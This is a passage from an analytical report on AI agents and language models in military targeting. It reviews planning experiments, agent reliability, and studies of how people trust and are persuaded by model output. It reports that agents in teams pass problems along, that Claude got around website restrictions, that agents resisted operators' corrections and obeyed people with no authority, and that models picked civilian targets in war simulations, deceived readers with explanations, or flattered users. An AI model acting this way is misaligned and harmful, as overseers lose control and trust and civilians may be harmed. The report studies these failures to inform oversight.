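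An experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College shows more clearly how a chain of agents works. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) compares two student teams on mission analysis, the step in Army planning where the staff works out its tasks, assumptions, limits and risks. One team of 14 worked mainly by hand. The other, a team of two, built agents on Vantage, the Army's Palantir platform.

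The large team took about five hours, or roughly 70 person-hours. The small team took two hours, including one to set up the agents, or about four person-hours. The agents' problem and mission statements were clearer and more concise than the students'. The agents' brief scored 60 percent "equivalence" to the human brief, or 90 percent without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. This score measures similarity, though, so an improvement on the human brief could lower it, and a mistake that both teams made would raise it.

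The small team used four agents. One read all the scenario documents and drafted estimates, a second analyzed the enemy and the terrain, and a third combined their work. The fourth wrote the slides from the other agents' output, without access to the original documents. If the first agent had misread the order, the fourth would have had no source to check against and would have repeated the mistake in a well-written brief. The brief lacked risk assessments, and the experimenters traced such gaps to their own instructions.

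The article acknowledges that a coherent brief can hide disagreements that a human staff would raise. It says people will validate the output and treat it as skeptically as any staff recommendation. This is sensible, but the experiment did not test whether two people can validate work that fourteen used to produce in the time available to them.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a Breaking Defense item about a Scale AI e-book, planning teams completed mission analysis 36 percent faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. The figure has circulated since the fall of 2026, but the tester is identified only as "a leading defense research organization". The advertisement for the e-book, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, applies the figure to strategic and operational planning as a whole. If mission analysis took a fifth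 of the planning time, saving 36 percent of it would shorten the whole process by only about 7 percent. The study would be worth publishing because it used control groups.

### Ten steps at 97 percent

Most of these tests scored one step or one finished product, but an agent that prepares a strike option has to get a series of steps right. If there are ten steps, each 97 percent reliable, with independent errors, and any error spoils the result, the agent will succeed about 74 percent of the time (0.97^10).

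Suppose a reviewer checks the packages at the end, catching half of the faulty ones and never stopping a sound one. Out of 1,000 packages, about 737 are sound and 263 are faulty. The reviewer stops 132 of the faulty ones, so 868 packages reach the commander, and 131 of them (15 percent) still contain an error. If a hurried reviewer caught only one faulty package in five, 22 percent of the packages reaching the commander would contain an error.

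The reviewers could instead check every step and correct half of the errors as they occur. Each step would then be 98.5 percent reliable, and all ten would succeed 86 percent of the time. That is about as good as the checkpoint at the end and takes ten checks instead of one, but the early checks are easier. Someone who only has to decide whether the vehicle is a launcher can concentrate on the image, and if it is actually a crane truck, correcting the error then saves the work of matching weapons to it. A reviewer at the end sees three well-developed plans that treat the vehicle's identification as a launcher as settled.

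Without a reviewer, each step in a ten-step process would have to be about 99.5 percent reliable for the whole process to succeed 95 percent of the time. The best DASH 3 tool reached 97 percent validity on one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's model. If every step did as well, 67 percent of the plans would contain no errors.

Real agents may do better or worse than this. An agent that receives an error message when a database query fails can try again and so correct some mistakes, but it receives no such message when a query returns the wrong building. Errors also differ in importance, since a wrong fuel estimate may delay an aircraft, while a wrong identification may lead to a strike that kills a family.

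### Simulated wars and the choice of civilian targets

A plan can be valid in the Air Force's sense and still be unlawful or reckless. Researchers have studied this mainly by having models play the leaders of invented countries. In the best-known early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), five models each ran eight countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases the models used nuclear weapons. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old.

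*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted that simulation to study targeting. Six invented countries, all run by the same model, face a 14-turn aerial crisis. In each turn, every country picks three actions from a menu of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to strikes on hospitals. Another model summarizes what happened and starts the next turn. Three models each played 30 simulations.

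| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets struck per simulation | Dual-use targets struck per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Civilian targets here are commercial airports, refugee camps, religious gatherings, hospitals and residential areas. Dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, serve both civilians and the military. Six countries take three actions in each of 14 turns, for up to 252 actions per simulation. Strikes on civilian targets were rare even for Llama, at around 1.4 percent of actions, but that is still far too many for a system that supports real operations. The only statistically clear difference in the number of civilian targets struck was between Llama and Gemini.

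Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected death toll, averaged from three historical attacks. These tolls ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average expected toll of the chosen targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall sees this as a warning about letting models revise plans over many rounds. The rise could also reflect the course of the war, because each country was responding to attacks by the others. Human players might have escalated too, but the study has no human comparison.

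The setting affected the models' choices in some cases. Gemini chose 82 percent more dual-use strikes when the crisis was set in the Middle East than in the South China Sea, although only the region's name had changed. An intelligence officer would want to know whether a model also interprets ambiguous reports differently depending on the region.

The benchmark is a poor guide to how often Maven's models would propose an illegal strike. Drinkall acknowledges that half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and that the models were ordinary commercial versions. The models also played heads of state, whereas a targeting assistant works under a staff with rules and lawyers. A simple program can also check every proposed target against the no-strike list and block a listed hospital.

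Dual-use targets are harder to handle with a list because a railway station, for example, may be a lawful target on the night troops pass through it but not the next morning. The decision depends on facts that a model would summarize for the commander. All three models chose dual-use targets often and at similar rates. Drinkall also saved each simulated country's written reasoning for later research. Comparing the reasons given for attacking a power station with those for attacking a hospital might show whether a model can make both sound equally necessary.

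Drinkall concludes that choosing a model also means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. The evidence is modest, since most differences between the models were small or uncertain, but it is a good reason to compare models this way before switching. The Pentagon has not published such a comparison for Maven's move from Claude to ChatGPT and Grok.

### Teams of agents and who oversees them

Evidence from civilian work suggests that agents check less in teams than alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on software and consulting tasks and found that agents in teams also more often ignored problems or passed them along, much as people do when responsibility is shared. Having the agents criticize one another's work did not reliably help. Teams did better when one agent was the safety lead, or when a coordinating agent published a safety specification.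 A team of targeting agents might fail to check the no-strike list because each agent's instructions imply that another agent handles it.

Agents also sometimes get past obstacles that should stop them. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal but cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. A targeting agent that cannot open the no-strike list should report this and stop. If it finds an old copy elsewhere and carries on, the finished package will look complete even though the agent used an old list.

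Correcting an agent may be harder than it seems. Washington Technology's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* cites Cornell University researchers who describe an "illusion of control", in which an agent can absorb a correction or resist an operator's assessment without anyone noticing. It also cites a study by scientists from Harvard, MIT and elsewhere in which agents obeyed people with no authority over them and disclosed sensitive information. The article is mainly about a company that sells a rival military agent and benefits from such worries, but the studies are by academics.

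Supporters of agents have a good case that they can help with staff work. Planners spend hundreds of hours collecting data from old and incompatible systems, and software that does this leaves them more time to think. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, expects Agent Network to give commanders "faster access to better information" while people make every targeting decision. The DASH results make the claimed speed believable, and the best tool's results in DASH 3 suggest that quality can improve too.

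In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer recommend replacing large headquarters staffs with smaller ones that use AI. They argue that these smaller staffs produce better options faster and are harder for an enemy to disrupt. They also want officers to verify recommendations and take over if the networks fail, which would be harder with fewer officers. The Pentagon's digital and AI office paid for the work, and Strohmeyer is a director at Scale AI.

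Scale AI is more cautious about reliability than its slogans suggest. It acknowledges that standard measures of AI reliability "remain immature" and warns that "a convincing rationale can mask manipulation or error". It therefore wants the Pentagon to test what agents do rather than rely on the reasons they give. It also recommends limiting each agent's permissions and watching its behavior after deployment.

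A defense intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network told Defense One that many offices are beginning to use agents and that people are enthusiastic about building their own. The official said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. The Pentagon could start by governing the agents whose output can reach a target folder. These would have to include some that seem to have little to do with targeting, such as an agent that translates intercepted messages, because a mistranslated word can become the evidence for a strike.

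## Experiments on people: prose, scores and track displays

An error in a target file leads to a wrong strike only if the people who review the file accept it. The closest published test of how future officers treat a machine's advice is *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young members of the public, from nine countries, who had attended university.

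### Aircraft identification at West Point

Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they played ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received advice that supposedly came from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong. One sentence called the aircraft friendly or hostile, and another described how well tested the adviser was. The advice contained no reasons and no text from a language model, so the experiment tests how people respond to a label.

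In the easier rounds with an algorithm, where a careful look would settle the matter, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the algorithm in 3.9 percent of rounds and the public in 9.0 percent. Those percentages are based on all such rounds, including those in which the algorithm was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimate 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3), after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI.

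Cadets also changed their answers more often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of cases) than when told testing was still under way (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made almost no difference to them. Neither the testing nor the type of adviser had much effect on the public. The cadets' response is sensible if the description of the testing is true, but it also suggests that a vendor's assurance could sway them.

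Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Skill may also explain them. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their answer when an adviser disagrees. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this effect, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

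The paper's figures for algorithm aversion are harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected the algorithm's correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent. These rates seem to count everyone who kept their first answer after correct advice, including people who were already right. The design would have given 236 cadets about 524 easy rounds with an algorithm, and the analysis covers 516, so it can hardly be limited to rounds in which the advice contradicted the cadet's first answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often these cadets ignored correct advice, although it is good evidence that they seldom followed incorrect advice.

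### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Crews with real displays have made both kinds of error. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The Navy's investigation found that the system had recorded the plane climbing, while sailors reported that it was descending toward the ship.

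In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defense crews trusted their displays too much. On March 23, a battery's software classified a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait as an incoming anti-radar missile. The crew received no friendly identification signal from the jet, fired in self-defense and killed both airmen. The classification rules were broad enough to fit a friendly jet returning to base, but the symbol on the crew's screen didn't show that. Ten days later, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

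A display that is usually right can make this problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Experiments therefore have to compare prose with displays that people already misuse. A sentence might sometimes have helped. For example, "Flight 655 is climbing" would have been harder to misread than a changing altitude reading, though a frightened crew might have dismissed that too.

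### Explanations with right and wrong advice

Researchers were testing explanations of AI recommendations before chatbots became common. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had 1,626 participants judge whether beer and book reviews were positive and answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw its recommendation and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation. For reviews, it highlighted the influential words, and for the LSAT, it was a short argument written by an expert.

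The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and score reached 89 percent, and those who also saw the standard explanation reached 88 percent. Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's top answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, it improved accuracy even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes.

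Later experiments used text from language models. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people factual questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. The answers came alone, with a supporting paragraph, with links to sources, or with both. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave five groups of 25 high school graduates science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them. Each person judged eight answers, four of which were wrong.

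| Experiment | Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| | Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| | Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| | Model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
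| | Summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, an explanation on its own made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. People often accepted wrong answers throughout the experiment because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Sources on their own worked better, raising acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by 10, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. The links were real and mostly accurate, which a model's citations may not be.

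People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. One such answer claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People accepted 69.7 percent of wrong answers with contradictions like this, against 83.3 percent of those with consistent explanations. Prose can therefore expose an error, but people usually missed or ignored the contradiction. Better models will probably contradict themselves less often, which would give reviewers fewer clues that an answer is wrong.

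The figures only partly support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that both the full reasoning and the one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. One-sided arguments raised both, but the rise for wrong answers was about four judgments out of a hundred, which could easily be chance. Participants found these arguments the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written them afterward.

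The US Army Research Laboratory took part in the experiment that comes closest to comparing a bare label with a paragraph. For *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues recruited 320 people online to predict whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Participants saw GPT-4o's prediction either alone or with a paragraph in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. GPT-4o's predictions were right about 67 to 76 percent of the time.

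People with neutral paragraphs followed the model significantly more often than people who saw only its prediction, but they were no more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that acceptance of wrong predictions had risen at least as much as acceptance of right ones. The extremely persuasive paragraphs didn't improve accuracy either, and people took longer to decide after reading them. That delay would matter in dynamic targeting, and it doesn't include any wait for the full paragraph to appear on the screen.

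Explanations do not always change decisions. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eye movements as they considered an AI's suggestions for a hospital's shift plan. When there was an explanation, they spent more time looking at it and less time looking at the plan, but they accepted about as many suggestions as they did without one. The equivalent in targeting would be a reviewer who spends more time reading the written explanation and less time looking at the image.

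### Length and confidence

People can also become more confident in a decision without becoming more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. They were right 37.0 percent of the time alone, 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8 percent after then seeing an explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

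Length alone can raise people's confidence in a model's answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. In part of the study, they varied the length of the explanation. For one model, the long version typically had 115 words and the short one 34, while the briefest had about nine and gave only the answer and a level of confidence. People trusted the long versions most, but the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50 percent if people guessed. It was 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with the briefest answers.

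The models' internal probabilities scored between 75 and 78 percent, while people reading the models' normal explanations scored about 59 or 60 percent on the same measure. Showing a score on the screen could have given readers some of the information that the explanations left out.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no such rise in confidence. People rated their confidence in their own decisions at 5.7 or 5.8 out of seven whether they saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict or no explanation. Their confidence dropped slightly when the AI's advice was wrong or its certainty was low. An explanation's subject may therefore matter as well as its length.

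### Prose and probabilities compared

Cohen and colleagues also compared text with numbers directly, and the better format depended on the task. Each participant solved ten problems with an AI that was right on six. Each group of 20 people saw the AI's answer either alone or with one kind of support. The probability groups saw the AI's probability for every possible answer, whereas many track displays show only a single score.

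| Task | Support | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Model-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| LSAT logic | Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| | Model-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| | Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the visual puzzles, people shown probabilities corrected more than twice as many of the AI's errors as people shown prose. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and different models advised the two groups, so some of the mistakes may have been easier to see. On the LSAT questions, people shown prose got 72.5 percent right, against 47.0 percent for people shown probabilities and 60 percent for the AI alone. This is the best evidence for written explanations, because people shown prose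 used more of the right advice and corrected more of the wrong advice, though they still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

The difference between the tasks makes sense, because everything needed to check an LSAT argument is on the page. A reader can compare each step with the question and may find the flaw. With a visual puzzle, the reader still has to see the pattern that the explanation describes. Targeting involves both kinds of work. Deciding whether a blurred shape is a launcher is more like the visual puzzles. Checking whether five reports justify calling a building a command post is closer to the LSAT, although a reviewer often cannot see all the evidence behind those reports.

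### "High confidence", 85 percent and "not sure"

Designers also have to choose how to express uncertainty. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a single chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Depending on the group, the answer came with a verbal label such as "high confidence", a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, source icons with a sentence about how far experts agreed, or nothing. Before learning whether the answer was right, people trusted the chatbot most with the verbal label and least with the percentage. The differences were small and disappeared once people found out.

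High-confidence indicators raised the perceived accuracy of answers from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Right answers scored 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the indicator affected ratings about as much as correctness did. It raised ratings of wrong answers about as much as those of right ones. Trusting the indicator is reasonable if confidence usually tracks accuracy, but the researchers had assigned it without regard to accuracy. They measured opinions of one screenshot, and a reviewer who sees hundreds of scores might learn how reliable they are.

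A number can be as ambiguous as a word if nobody explains what it measures. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, who disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Some staff at Central Command apparently made a similar assumption when they expected Maven to flag stale intelligence.

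Plain wording can help people judge an answer's reliability when it reflects the model's real uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues had models begin their answers with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and people's trust closely followed the wording. The researchers then selected the cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal probability, and found that people had judged reliability better in those cases than with normal explanations. This was a simulation based on existing responses, so a display that matches wording to probability for every answer still needs a direct test.

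People's own answers did not improve, because they knew that the model might be wrong but not what the right answer was. Target reviewers are in a better position because they can reject a nomination or ask for another image without knowing what the building is.

### One hundred nominations

Average accuracy can hide a dangerous change in the kinds of errors people make. In an invented example, reviewers receive 100 target nominations, of which 10 are wrong. When they see only a score, they approve 85 percent of the right ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones. When prose is added, they approve 95 percent of the right ones and 70 percent of the wrong ones. Their overall accuracy rises from 82.5 to 88.5 percent, but the number of wrong nominations they approve rises from four to seven.

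| Outcome | Score alone | Score and prose |
|---|---|---|
| Right targets approved | 76.5 | 85.5 |
| Right targets rejected | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| Wrong targets approved | 4 | 7 |
| Wrong targets rejected | 6 | 3 |
| Correct decisions | 82.5 | 88.5 |

With prose, correct decisions rise from 82.5 to 88.5, an improvement a vendor could truthfully advertise, but wrong targets approved also rise, from 4 to 7. Since prose adds nine right approvals and three wrong ones, it is better only if approving a wrong target is less than three times as bad as rejecting a right one. Few commanders would put the ratio that low, because they can usually look again at a rejected target the next day but cannot undo a strike on a school.

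The result also depends on how many nominations are wrong. At these rates, prose increases the number of correct decisions whenever fewer than one nomination in four is wrong. A trial with mostly correct nominations would make persuasive prose look good even if it weakened reviewers' ability to catch errors. Reporting approval rates separately for right and wrong targets would show whether it had.

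The increase from 40 to 70 percent is much larger than any in the experiments above. If prose had only the effect that explanations without sources had in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, it would add about ten right approvals and 0.5 wrong ones per 100 nominations. Prose would then do net harm only if a commander considered a wrong approval more than 20 times as bad as a missed target, as some would, particularly for targets in a city. Whether prose does net harm therefore depends on the measured rates, which nobody has published for targeting staff.

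### The case for prose

A score reduces several kinds of doubt to one number. A vehicle may score 0.72 because the image is blurred, or because the image is sharp but the vehicle resembles two different types. The reviewer should ask for a better image in the first case and for other evidence, such as radio emissions, in the second. A one-sentence explanation can distinguish these cases. It can also name the most likely alternative, such as a fuel truck, or add context that a score leaves out, such as a funeral nearby.

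The experiments give this argument some support. Of the five groups in the study by Palod and colleagues, the one that saw arguments for and against an answer was the least likely to accept wrong answers. It also accepted more right answers than the group that saw no explanation. However, it still accepted 46.9 percent of the wrong answers, and its advantage is uncertain because it had only 25 people. Still, the result suggests that prose giving both sides may be a better design than the usual one-sided paragraph. The LSAT result also suggests that prose can work better when a reader can check the argument on the page.

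Stated doubts help reviewers only if they reflect real uncertainty. If a model adds "the image is partly obscured" to every paragraph, reviewers will learn to skip the phrase. Like a stated reason, a stated doubt may also be unrelated to the model's answer. Testers can check and correct scores more easily than words such as "likely".

A display can show prose alongside a score and an image, so a military does not have to choose between them. It is not yet known how adding a paragraph to the score and image that reviewers already have would affect the number of wrong approvals. An easy first test would be to repeat the West Point task with two model-written sentences about the wings and tail added to the advice for half the cadets.

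## Experiments on how far fluent AI text persuades

In those experiments, the explanations were meant to help people judge an answer. Other researchers have told language models to change people's minds and measured how far the models succeeded. Several of these studies also compared the models with people who had a strong incentive to win the argument. That comparison matters for a targeting staff because an officer would otherwise write the brief, and officers argue for their conclusions too.

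### Debates, quizzes and political conversations

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Salvi and colleagues had 820 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more afterward were 81.7 percent higher than after a debate with a person. Without that information, the odds were 21.3 percent higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

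Personal data mattered much less in a larger study. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults exchange messages about a political issue with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. Each model argued for a set position, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Tailoring the arguments to the person added only 0.43 points. Of the eight instructions tested, telling the model to present facts and evidence worked best. It shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible.

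The models' claims were often wrong, however. Overall, 81 percent passed an automated check that the researchers had validated against professional fact-checkers. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, but only 62 percent were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78 percent were accurate. That works out to nine or more false claims per conversation, compared with about two.

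The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims overall. When the researchers told a Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used quiz questions because, unlike political opinions, they have correct answers. Participants earned money for right answers while a chat partner tried to steer them toward one of two options. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding.

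| Chat partner | Right answers when the partner argued for the right option | Right answers when the partner argued for the wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude raised quiz scores more than human persuaders did when it argued for right answers, and lowered them more when it argued for wrong ones. On these figures, listening to it would improve a quiz score only if it argued for the right answer more than about 55 percent of the time. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was clearly more persuasive than people only when it argued for wrong answers. That comparison is weaker because it reused the human persuaders from the first experiment.

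Claude's advantage over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by about one point per question, mainly when Claude argued for wrong answers. People who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed it less afterward. Target reviewers can learn in the same way only if they already know what a given building is, or find out soon enough to connect the mistake with the tool.

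Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested short labels with or without a reason, a format closer to a target brief. GPT-3, a model from 2020, told 1,192 people whether news headlines or trivia statements were true. Calling a false headline true raised belief in it by 0.71 points on a five-point scale, and adding a deceptive reason raised it by another 0.32. Reasons that did not logically support the label were less convincing. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it more after reading a deceptive reason for it.

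Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may partly be because an honest explanation often supports what the reader already thinks, which leaves little to change. One of the sample trivia items appears to have its answer reversed. It treats "the black box in a plane is black" as true, but flight recorders are bright orange. The results above come from the headlines, which different participants rated.

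### Newer models against champion debaters

Experiments that compare the persuasiveness of models and people have produced conflicting results, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation to context. The strongest evidence on newer models comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the human persuaders included crowd workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

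The models moved opinion by about 13 points, more than any human group. Crowd workers moved it by 4.7 points and the debaters by 8.3. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap, which closed only when the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Shift in opinion |
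|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 8.3 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 9.7 points |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | About 10 points |
| AI without limits | 294 | Under 1 | 13 to 14 points |

The models could also influence how much people donated. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with Claude raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

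When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the models' effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is a serious limitation for an election campaign, but it matters less for a commander, who may approve a strike within minutes of reading a brief.

### Claims, speed, tone and fluency

The best-supported explanation for the models' success is the number of factual claims they make, accurate or not. In the 2026 study, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in average persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. Listeners were also poor at noticing errors, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up.

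The experiment with slower, shorter messages cannot show which change mattered, because speed and length were reduced together and the number of claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Separating these effects would take more versions, such as long messages that arrive slowly and quick ones that contain few claims. In a statistical comparison, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which is some evidence against length alone as the explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long messages that arrive instantly may also leave people less chance to think of objections.

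Evidence is mixed on whether a confident tone makes AI text more persuasive. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used words such as "completely" and "totally" more than people did, and linked those words to its advantage. But DeepSeek used them even more often than Claude and was less persuasive. The newer models in the 2026 study used them less than the human persuaders did and were still more persuasive. A confident tone may help, but it doesn't seem to be necessary. Neither study deliberately varied tone. Steyvers and colleagues did vary how models expressed certainty, but their experiments measured trust in an answer, not whether people changed their minds.

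None of these studies isolates fluency either. A model's prose differs from a person's in grammar, length, vocabulary and content all at once. The models in the quiz experiment wrote longer sentences and used harder words than the people did, so their advantage did not come from being easier to read. Danry and colleagues found no statistical differences between their honest and deceptive explanations in length, reading level or emotional tone, so those features probably don't explain why the deceptive ones changed more minds.

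Of the mechanisms, agreement with what the reader already believes is the hardest to judge from this research. In the 2026 study, the AI was more persuasive than people by 8.7 points among listeners who began fairly opposed to its position and by 3.7 points among those who began fairly favorable. The gap was smaller in the second group partly because people who already agree have less room to move. The researchers also assigned the model a side in all the conversation experiments. A model that could choose its side might simply take the listener's, which is what most worries writers on military AI.

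### Sycophancy and the "digital yes-men" argument

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. In *Digital Yes-Men*, Kwik (2025) applies the idea to software that helps militaries choose targets. He argues that a model that agrees with officers aggravates their existing biases in the short term and leads the whole organization to trust the software too much in the long term. A summary by the Asser Institute (2025), the Dutch research center where he works, gives the example of an assistant that tells an officer an objective is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing.

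The institute traces sycophancy to the polite, affirming human writing that models learn from and to raters' preference for answers that agree with them. Developers can train models on examples that challenge a false assumption, or penalize agreement when it is wrong. Kwik thinks these methods can never remove sycophancy completely, so officers also need training in how to phrase their questions.

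Chinese and Indian military publications have raised this concern too. Liu Zhen (2026) reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, called sycophancy a "severe threat" and warned that models could endorse a choice a commander had already made and ignore the alternatives. *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement* (2026), in an Indian military journal, similarly describes AI as the commander's echo chamber. All of these are arguments about what could happen, not measurements of officers using such tools.

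The United Nations University summarizes SycEval, a test of civilian use in which models from three companies were sycophantic in 58 percent of responses. That total needs careful reading because it includes the 44 percent in which the model changed a wrong answer to a right one after the user objected. In 15 percent, the model gave up a right answer for a wrong one. This dangerous kind of sycophancy is common enough to matter, though newer models may do better or worse.

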